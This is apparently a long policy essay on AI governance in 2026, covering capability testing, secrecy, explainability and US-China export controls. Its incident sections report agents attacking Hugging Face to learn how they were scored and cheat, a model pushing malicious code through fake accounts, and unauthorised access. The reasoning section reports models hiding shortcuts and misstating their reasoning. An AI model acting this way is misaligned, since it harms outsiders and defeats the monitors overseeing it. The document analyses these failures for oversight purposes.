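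Tests also become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview solved most of the existing ones, so a higher score no longer meant much, and it might have remembered published solutions to old flaws from its training. Carlini and colleagues therefore had it look for unknown flaws in real software. This is a much better test, but the results are themselves dangerous. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, and the company withheld the details.

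The most informative tests tend to produce results that nobody can safely publish, and a consumer regulator would face this problem as much as an intelligence agency would. Some measures can limit the resulting loss of accountability. For many of its withheld reports, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the text, and promised to release each report after the flaw is repaired. Anyone can then recompute the code and check whether the company altered the report. An agency with a classified threshold could do something similar, so that a later inquiry could check that officials had not changed the threshold for a particular company.

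Commercial secrecy limits outside testers too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check those conclusions properly. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

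### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, two tests of hacking skills got out of control and affected outsiders. The larger incident was the break-in that led 15 attorneys general to write to OpenAI. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and meant to keep each one isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat.

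The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Even with this access, they warn that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Nobody could have foreseen the course of the attack, but a company that sets thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks can foresee that some may hack something they should not. If a court accepts this, ordinary liability law will cover more of the unexpected harm from AI than supporters of special security rules suggest.

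The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing seven models with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off to see the most they could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had 43 runs in total, so it took unsanctioned action in about one in five of them.

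In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation for the institute. The model often concluded, through faulty reasoning, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A tester therefore learns little about what a model will do by asking it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

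Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One took place in January, but the company discovered it only in August. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes, since OpenAI's agents found a way out while AISI had deliberately allowed outside access. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. That is somewhat encouraging, because testers can fix poor monitoring even if they can't predict what a model will do.

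### Rules that take a year

AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If a specialist body can fall behind, a legislature will find it even harder to keep up.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of the pace. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If a rule takes twelve months from first draft to first use, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of

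$$2^{12/3.6}\approx 2^{3.3}\approx 10.$$

At the current rate, officials who started with models that could complete three-hour tasks would finish with models that could complete thirty-hour tasks. This is an illustration, not a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the older rate, from 2019 to 2025, as a little less than two doublings a year. At that rate, task length would grow less than fourfold.

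The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. An error of that size would turn the tenfold increase into an eightfold to thirteenfold one. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. A law that set its threshold as a time horizon in hours would therefore rest on an uncertain number.

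A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times longer than what OpenAI's models manage in practice, and 41 times longer for Google's. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

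Both points are reasons to doubt that AI is improving tenfold a year at everything, but they are less reassuring about hacking. A computer can check many of the results, for example by detecting whether a program crashes, so an attacker does not need a model that succeeds 80% of the time. In the OpenBSD search, one cheap successful run out of a thousand was enough.

The sensible response is to put the duty to test in the statute and leave the numerical threshold to an agency, which can update it. This makes the choice of agency more important, because the agency will decide much of what the law means.

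### Should security agencies do the testing?

A good test of a model's hacking ability needs resources that security agencies have. Only they can test a model on classified networks, and they know the most about which flaws foreign attackers already use. They are used to keeping results secret when those results would help an attacker. They can also act within days, which matters if a test shows that a model about to go on sale could disable a power grid.

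But that argument depends on the kind of ability the testers find, not just on unpredictability. Drug regulators also deal with products whose effects nobody can predict from the design. They respond with trials, gradual approval and reports of side effects, mostly under published rules. The July incidents involved no adversary, since the agents were pursuing tasks their own testers had set. These incidents were safety failures, and an agency that starts by asking who the adversary is may struggle to notice them.

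Unpredictability can even be a reason not to rely on a security agency. If nobody knows which ability will appear next, it is risky to leave the search to people who look for a short list of known threats. A model that is very good at manipulating lonely teenagers might pass every test for hacking and weapons. Different kinds of testers are more likely to find different surprises, provided they can learn from each other. Outsiders know as much as they do about the July incidents because AISI published its findings and OpenAI let independent researchers in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to make this routine by recording such incidents and having independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst.

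A security mandate also doesn't guarantee competence or capacity. AISI had "security" in its name when it ran a dangerous test without purpose-built monitoring. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, has lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from the office of Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the administration. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

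The case for involving security agencies is therefore good for tests that need secret information, but much weaker for giving them control of the whole process. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the US order of June 2026 with the EU's AI Act. The Act gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts. Secret intelligence may well help officials decide where a threshold should lie, but if the threshold itself is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to companies they like and companies they are in dispute with.

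One workable arrangement would have security agencies run classified tests while a civilian body sets the general rules and hears appeals. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over the work of Project Glasswing. Britain already has part of such an arrangement, since AISI belongs to the science ministry and has security partners, although it cannot block a release.

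## What follows when nobody can explain a model's decisions?

A test can show that a model breaks into networks or turns down too many loan applicants from one district, but it usually can't show why. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as who built it, what it is for and how often it errs. Explainability means giving reasons for a particular output. Interpretability means understanding the internal computation that produced that output.

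Suppose a bank refuses a loan on a model's advice. The bank is transparent if it tells the applicant that it used a model with a known error rate. It gives her an explanation if it adds that her income was too low. Somebody would have to look inside the model or run a careful experiment on it to establish that her income, not her postcode, drove the result. Usage varies, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats explainability and interpretability as the same thing.

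### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and describe any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override an output and stop the system.

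Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if an organisation relied on certain kinds of high-risk system for the decision, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these articles requires anyone to understand the model's internal computation. The bank could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that a model produced a risk score, that an employee gave the score great weight, and that low income was the main reason. That tells the applicant what to dispute, though it doesn't prove that the model relied on her income. The right can still help her a lot if an employee then reconsiders her application from scratch.

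Little is known yet about how regulators will judge such explanations. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

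### Plausible explanations and real causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this "chain of thought" may not fully explain the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

Barez and colleagues review several such experiments. Two models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a derivation that ended at 4. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. The model also added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, but when researchers asked for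 its method, it described carrying digits, as taught in school.

Newer evidence is more mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2026 test of 12 open-weight models, whose reasoning was faithful in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A long cyberattack may therefore be easier to monitor than a loan refusal, which a model can decide on without writing anything down. The loan applicant also needs to know whether the explanation in her own case is true, and an average is little help with that.

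Even an explanation that looks sincere can hide a failure. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied how models handle sources whose content they resist. A Claude Sonnet model often argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from the source. This looks responsible to someone who monitors only the reasoning. A monitor also needs the original instruction to see that the model did a different task from the one it was given.

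Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the pressure against shortcuts, or ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly, also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

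If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. The 61% fall was in vocabulary, so it does not show that the model cheated less. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the silence. This was one small run and was not part of any released model. Still, it is a warning to regulators, because a rule that punished companies for alarming passages in their models' reasoning would give them a reason to train those passages away.

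Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### What can interpretability certify?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's decisions by reading its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how much this helps. They first collected examples of odd behaviour in ordinary models and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

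They then asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent always had the transcript, and in some trials it could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models. The tools usually picked up both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

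The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a hidden quirk into a model and investigators try to find it. Interpretability can therefore give investigators useful leads and expose a false explanation, as in the trigonometry problem. Investigators can't yet use it to certify the reasons for an ordinary decision, and certifying that a model has no dangerous hidden aim would be much harder. The evidence is limited, because the models were fairly small and the researchers excluded methods that alter a model's internals. Those methods might work better.

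The experiments are more encouraging. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. A regulator with access to the bank's model could change an applicant's postcode, keep everything else the same and see whether the refusal disappears, which would answer her most important question without anyone needing to understand the model.

### Rules that work without reasons

A regulator who can't check a model's reasons can still test its behaviour, require a person to authorise its decisions, or restrict its use. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Authorisation makes a person responsible for each decision, but she may approve a bad one because the explanation is persuasive. Restriction requires the least knowledge of how the model works, but it gives up the benefits of the uses it rules out.

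Turobov compares four regional approaches to transparency for the AIxGEO project. They mostly rely on such substitutes, but they handle false explanations rather differently.

| Body | Main means of transparency | If the model's explanation is false |
|---|---|---|
| APEC | Policymakers consider whether AI is appropriate before its use, and people keep the final authority | An official remains answerable, but may have relied on the false explanation |
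| ASEAN | People learn that AI affected a decision about them | They still know that there is something to question |
| African Union | Explanations make sense within local ways of understanding | The account may be clear to everyone and still wrong |
| G20 | Members follow common principles such as accountability and fairness | Protection depends on each member's own checks |

ASEAN's approach is affected least when nobody can explain a model's decisions, because it makes no claim about the model's reasons. It also gives people the least information. A farmer who knows that AI rejected her crop insurance claim may not know what to dispute. The African Union asks for more and addresses a problem the others largely miss, that a technically correct explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. But the more a rule depends on explanations, the less effective it is when they are unreliable.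 Turobov's claim that the four approaches are functionally equivalent is therefore more convincing for disclosure than for reasons. As he describes them, none of the four depends on understanding a model's internals.

### Military and intelligence use

Human authorisation matters most in military and intelligence work, where agencies seldom publish tests or give reasons. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not apply to them. The Act does cover other remote biometric identification systems, and Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

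The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the result a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Officials can't fully understand how the AI reached its recommendation, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining what the officials did with it. The US Defense Department, for instance, uses AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and potential targets. If the system picks out a car, the analyst may not know why, and legislators may not know that AI was involved.

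The American rules leave much to the agencies. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, objects that it neither explains "appropriate" nor names who decides. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, but made no provision for publishing the lists. Authorisation also takes time. At an event at Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said that the US and its allies would need to respond to cyberattacks faster than people can, and that a clash between automated cyber tools could grow into a full conflict almost by accident. In such a case a person can approve the system in advance, but not each of its decisions.

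### Commercial secrecy

Companies add secrecy of their own, even when they give an outsider unusually good access. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment of the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

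The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed. In public, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

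Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. This reason deserves some weight, since many people who want more disclosure also want AI development to slow down. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

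METR did secure a useful safeguard. It could say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Reviews earlier in the year were less consistent. METR examined the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

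### Does a focus on security solve the problem?

Security-centred governance makes this problem unimportant for some purposes. To keep a flaw-finding model away from a hostile intelligence service, officials need to know what the model can do, and they can learn that from good tests without knowing how it works. A security agency might also obtain the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, because a government is not a competitor, and officials would then know more than they do now.

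Everyone else might know no more, or even less if the agency classified its findings along with its threshold for dangerous models. The loss is greatest when a government uses AI to make decisions about people. A traveller whom a model has placed on a watch list needs to know why, and a certificate that the model resists hackers doesn't tell her. In such cases, a focus on security mostly hides the problem. It may also make the agency's own decisions worse, because secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, as Deeks points out, and leaves fewer outsiders to correct officers who believe a false explanation.

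Some of this is avoidable. Patel points out that Congress has made the government review and release important opinions of the secret US surveillance court, often with redactions, and that the public learned a good deal about surveillance programmes from them. She suggests similar reviews or unclassified summaries for the agencies' lists of AI systems. Governments could also borrow from METR and require agencies to state when their public conclusions rest on secret evidence. An inspector with security clearance could run a low-cost experiment like that of Karvonen and colleagues, changing the nationality in a thousand watch-list cases and publishing how often the result changed.

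## How does rivalry between states change AI rules?

Even without rivals, governments would worry about AI models that behave in ways their developers did not expect and decisions that nobody can explain. Rivalry also makes them worry about how they compare with other countries, because officials see AI as a form of power.

Part of that power is military. Armed forces already use AI to search drone footage for targets, and a model that finds software flaws can find them in an enemy's networks. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), models like Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. The power is also economic, since a country whose companies sell AI worldwide can invest the income in the next generation of chips and models. But control over things that other countries can't easily replace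 has changed the rules most.

### Control of what others depend on

The standard account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019). They argue that global networks often grow lopsided, with a few points that have far more connections than the rest, although many people expected globalisation to spread power widely. A state with authority over such a point can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives, so a state may benefit from a chokepoint without ever closing it.

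Farrell and Newman explain that a state that is home to the right company also needs effective jurisdiction over the central point, and domestic institutions and norms that let it use that jurisdiction. They test this on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments across borders. US officials searched SWIFT data for terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. On the internet, US intelligence agencies could monitor a great deal of traffic, but the US government had no similar legal means of shutting other countries out.

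Chips are the tightest chokepoint in AI. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the chips that train advanced models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. US law reaches well beyond US soil because it can require a licence for goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The panopticon effect, the ability to monitor what passes through a network, is much weaker here because sellers may not know where a chip is once it has left the warehouse, which smugglers exploit.

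A state can use cloud providers under its jurisdiction to monitor customers and cut them off, because a provider knows who its customers are and roughly how much computing they use, and can close their accounts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business outside China, so most of the world's customers depend on companies that must obey US law. Cloud computing also weakens the controls on chips, because Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. US export law long treated this as a service that needed no licence.

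The leverage a state gets from an AI model depends on how the developer releases it. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can read their requests and refuse to serve them, and a government can order it to do so. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it in private. The state can then no longer use the developer to monitor or block use of that version, although the developer can still withhold the next one.

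### US chip controls and their reversals

The United States has used its position in chips more than its position in the other two layers, but has changed its approach several times.

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips | Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just under the limits |
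| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch those versions and extended licensing to dozens more countries | Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20 |
| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three groups and also covered the weights of the largest closed models | The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Officials agreed in July to allow sales again, and Nvidia agreed in August to hand over 15% of the revenue |
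| December 2025 | Announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the US government | A January 2026 rule let officials decide on applications case by case |

Nvidia's redesigns show a weakness of numerical limits, since a company with good engineers will build the best product the limit allows. The later reversals have more to do with a disagreement inside Washington. One side wants to deny China computing power. The other wants Chinese developers to keep buying American chips, both to keep them using Nvidia's software and to leave Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, with less money to improve its own chips. Both sides have a point. Farrell and Newman note that such controls could be overused, and a customer who fears losing access has good reason to pay for a substitute.

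Trade bargaining also influenced the US decision to allow sales of the H20 chip to China again. China has a chokepoint of its own because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several of them. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the resumed H20 sales to a deal on magnets. When a government trades a control for magnets or a share of the revenue, it is harder to believe that the control was essential to national security.

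The United States still restricts the most advanced chips, and some officials and legislators want to go further. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act, a bill meant to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. A weekly trade digest from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) lists both the bill and a budget request for stronger US export controls and enforcement. In August, the digest noted that the US export-control agency's report on 2025 described stricter licensing for China and made chipmaking equipment a priority for work with allies. The decision to sell the H200 seems inconsistent with this, though an agency can make one exception while tightening restrictions on other exports.

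The dispute has spread from chips to companies and models. In July Trivium China, a research firm, said Washington was moving to limit the spread of Chinese models in the United States. In October the Chinese commerce ministry objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the computing capacity of an American rival. If both use their chips equally well, a training run that takes the American company one month takes the Chinese company ten, and by then the American company may have moved on to a newer model.

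AsiaOne reports that the chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. It is hard to say how much of that lead is due to the controls, since Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia for some time anyway. But advanced chips are difficult to replace, so controls on them are likely to achieve more than controls on something China could easily make itself.

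### China's proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern solar power and biomedicine.

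China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. Exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws would require a licence, so a Chinese developer with a rival to Mythos would probably need permission to transfer the technology to a foreign buyer.

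The draft also sets numerical thresholds. Rong Zhihui (2026) explains in *No Running Away Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a Chinese magazine article, that a model's core technology needs a licence if training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The US diffusion framework used the same figure for operations in its January 2025 controls on model weights, so China appears to have copied part of the American controls it objects to.

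The ranking is the strangest of these conditions. Developers can count operations and parameters themselves, but a ranking depends on who draws it up and which tests they use. A model could also stop being covered because foreign competitors had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous. This makes some sense if the aim is to compete with other states, since an old model gives little advantage, but it is much weaker as a measure against misuse.

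The draft has broad exemptions, including one for technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong cites DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a top-ten model whose weights anyone can download. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, does not qualify for this exemption. In a Q&A published by CCTV News (2026), the commerce ministry explains that foreigners may still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. But installing a restricted model on a foreign bank's own computers would count as an export.

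China intends to use access as a reward as well as a restriction. Some exports would receive automatic licences, which the ministry says will take almost no time to obtain. These licences would cover open-source releases, data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad for their own use, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, would get extra help with exports for shared projects.

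From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology, even if the transfer had already begun. The duty covers selling the rights to a technology, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign person or company take control of its owner. Companies must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected value. In Farrell and Newman's terms this is a panopticon, since Beijing gets a record of who wants which Chinese technology before it has decided what to block.

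The rule on changes of control is probably in part a response to the case of Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December of that year, Meta announced that it would buy the company. Rong puts the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus declared in August that the deal was over. Registration allows officials to learn of such a deal before it happens.

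The first companies seem to have cleared China's draft export controls easily. Within days, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The report came from *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, which had an interest in calming investors. The commentary also contrasted the draft with American rules that treat countries differently, and presented China's approach as a neutral control on transfers. That is partly fair because the thresholds name no country, but the promise of extra help for members of one organisation favours some countries over others.

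The commerce ministry gives misuse as a main reason for the AI controls, including the risk that non-state groups could attack critical infrastructure. The ban on malicious-code technology fits that reason well. Industrial rivalry better explains the rules on chip design and foreign ownership. It also better explains why the same catalogue includes solar-cell manufacturing, although the ministry points to the use of solar technology in spacecraft and defence. Beijing also wants its companies to sell more abroad. In August it published a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help digital and AI firms compete internationally, Trivium China reported. The generous exemptions are probably an attempt to keep the controls without holding back those sales.

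### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Export controls add rules, but politicians also use rivalry to argue for removing rules at home. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by US states warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it never became law.

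The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the fullest version of the argument. It says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so rules that slow American companies weaken the country's strategic position. The argument has some force because American law mainly binds companies that do business in America, and a Chinese developer can publish a powerful model whatever Congress requires. If American developers had waited, the United States might face the same dangerous capability with less experience of it and fewer tools for defence.

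In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that even a small lead in AI protects a country better than oversight would. He accepts that AI creates security problems but questions whether deregulation solves them. It would do so, he argues, only if a lead in AI lasted, rules slowed companies down substantially, and racing ahead made a country safer overall.

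Abiri reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. There is good evidence that leads are short, though these figures are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to particular skills such as hacking. A short lead can still be valuable. The partners in Project Glasswing used theirs to repair software before similar models spread. But they had that time because Anthropic held its model back, which supports Abiri's case for safeguards at least as much as the case for speed.

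His second claim, that good rules often help innovation, is weaker. He relies partly on environmental law, where research has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. But both carmakers also benefited from subsidies. Car companies plan in years, so a six-month delay matters much less to them than it does in AI, where capabilities change within months. He also says investment flows towards regulated markets, but the United States attracts far more private AI investment than the EU.

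The third claim matters most. Abiri argues that, in the near term, deregulation removes protection against cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. In the medium term it lets knowledge about biological weapons spread, and in the long term it encourages states to deploy systems they cannot control. Each state cuts its safeguards because the others might do so, which leaves all of them more vulnerable.

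The effect of rivalry on AI rules depends largely on who suffers the harm. If an unsafe American model mostly helps criminals attack American hospitals, the United States gains from regulating it whatever China does. If the harm spreads across the world while the benefit of speed stays at home, each state has a reason to race, and good national rules won't be enough without some agreement between the rivals. The United States and China have begun to discuss such risks. Abiri's argument is more convincing for cyberattacks and theft, where a country's own safeguards protect it directly, than for long-term dangers, where one country's restraint may achieve little.

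The Action Plan also deregulates selectively. It directs officials to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for AI risks. But it also calls for tests of frontier models for national-security risks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and ways to verify where exported chips are. Rivalry therefore worked against technology-centred rules but strengthened several security-centred ones. The moratorium on state laws is a much better example of what Abiri criticises, because it would have blocked useful safety rules along with burdensome ones.

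### What can AI sovereignty deliver?

Most governments control none of the main chokepoints and have to buy AI from countries that do. In Paris, Vance warned other governments that buying technology from authoritarian regimes would leave them dependent on a foreign master. Europeans can apply the same reasoning to the United States, especially since June 2026, when Washington imposed an export-control order on Anthropic's newest models. Washington withdrew the order within weeks, as reported in a July issue of the Shenzhen digest, but foreign customers had learned that they could lose access suddenly.

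AI sovereignty is a state's ability to build, run or obtain AI without depending on a foreign government or company. Full independence would require a domestic supply of chips, chipmaking equipment, data centres, models and skilled people, and not even the United States has all of these. Other states have more modest practical aims, such as keeping important services running if a supplier cuts them off, keeping their data away from foreign agencies, and having enough expertise to change suppliers.

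The European Commission's technological sovereignty package of 2026 focuses on cloud computing and chips, through a Cloud and AI Development Act and a revision of the EU's Chips Act. The case for European cloud services is fairly strong. Three American companies hold about 70% of the European market, and US law can compel them to hand over data they store in Europe. European providers without American owners would reduce that exposure and make it harder for the US government to switch off a hospital's or ministry's computing.

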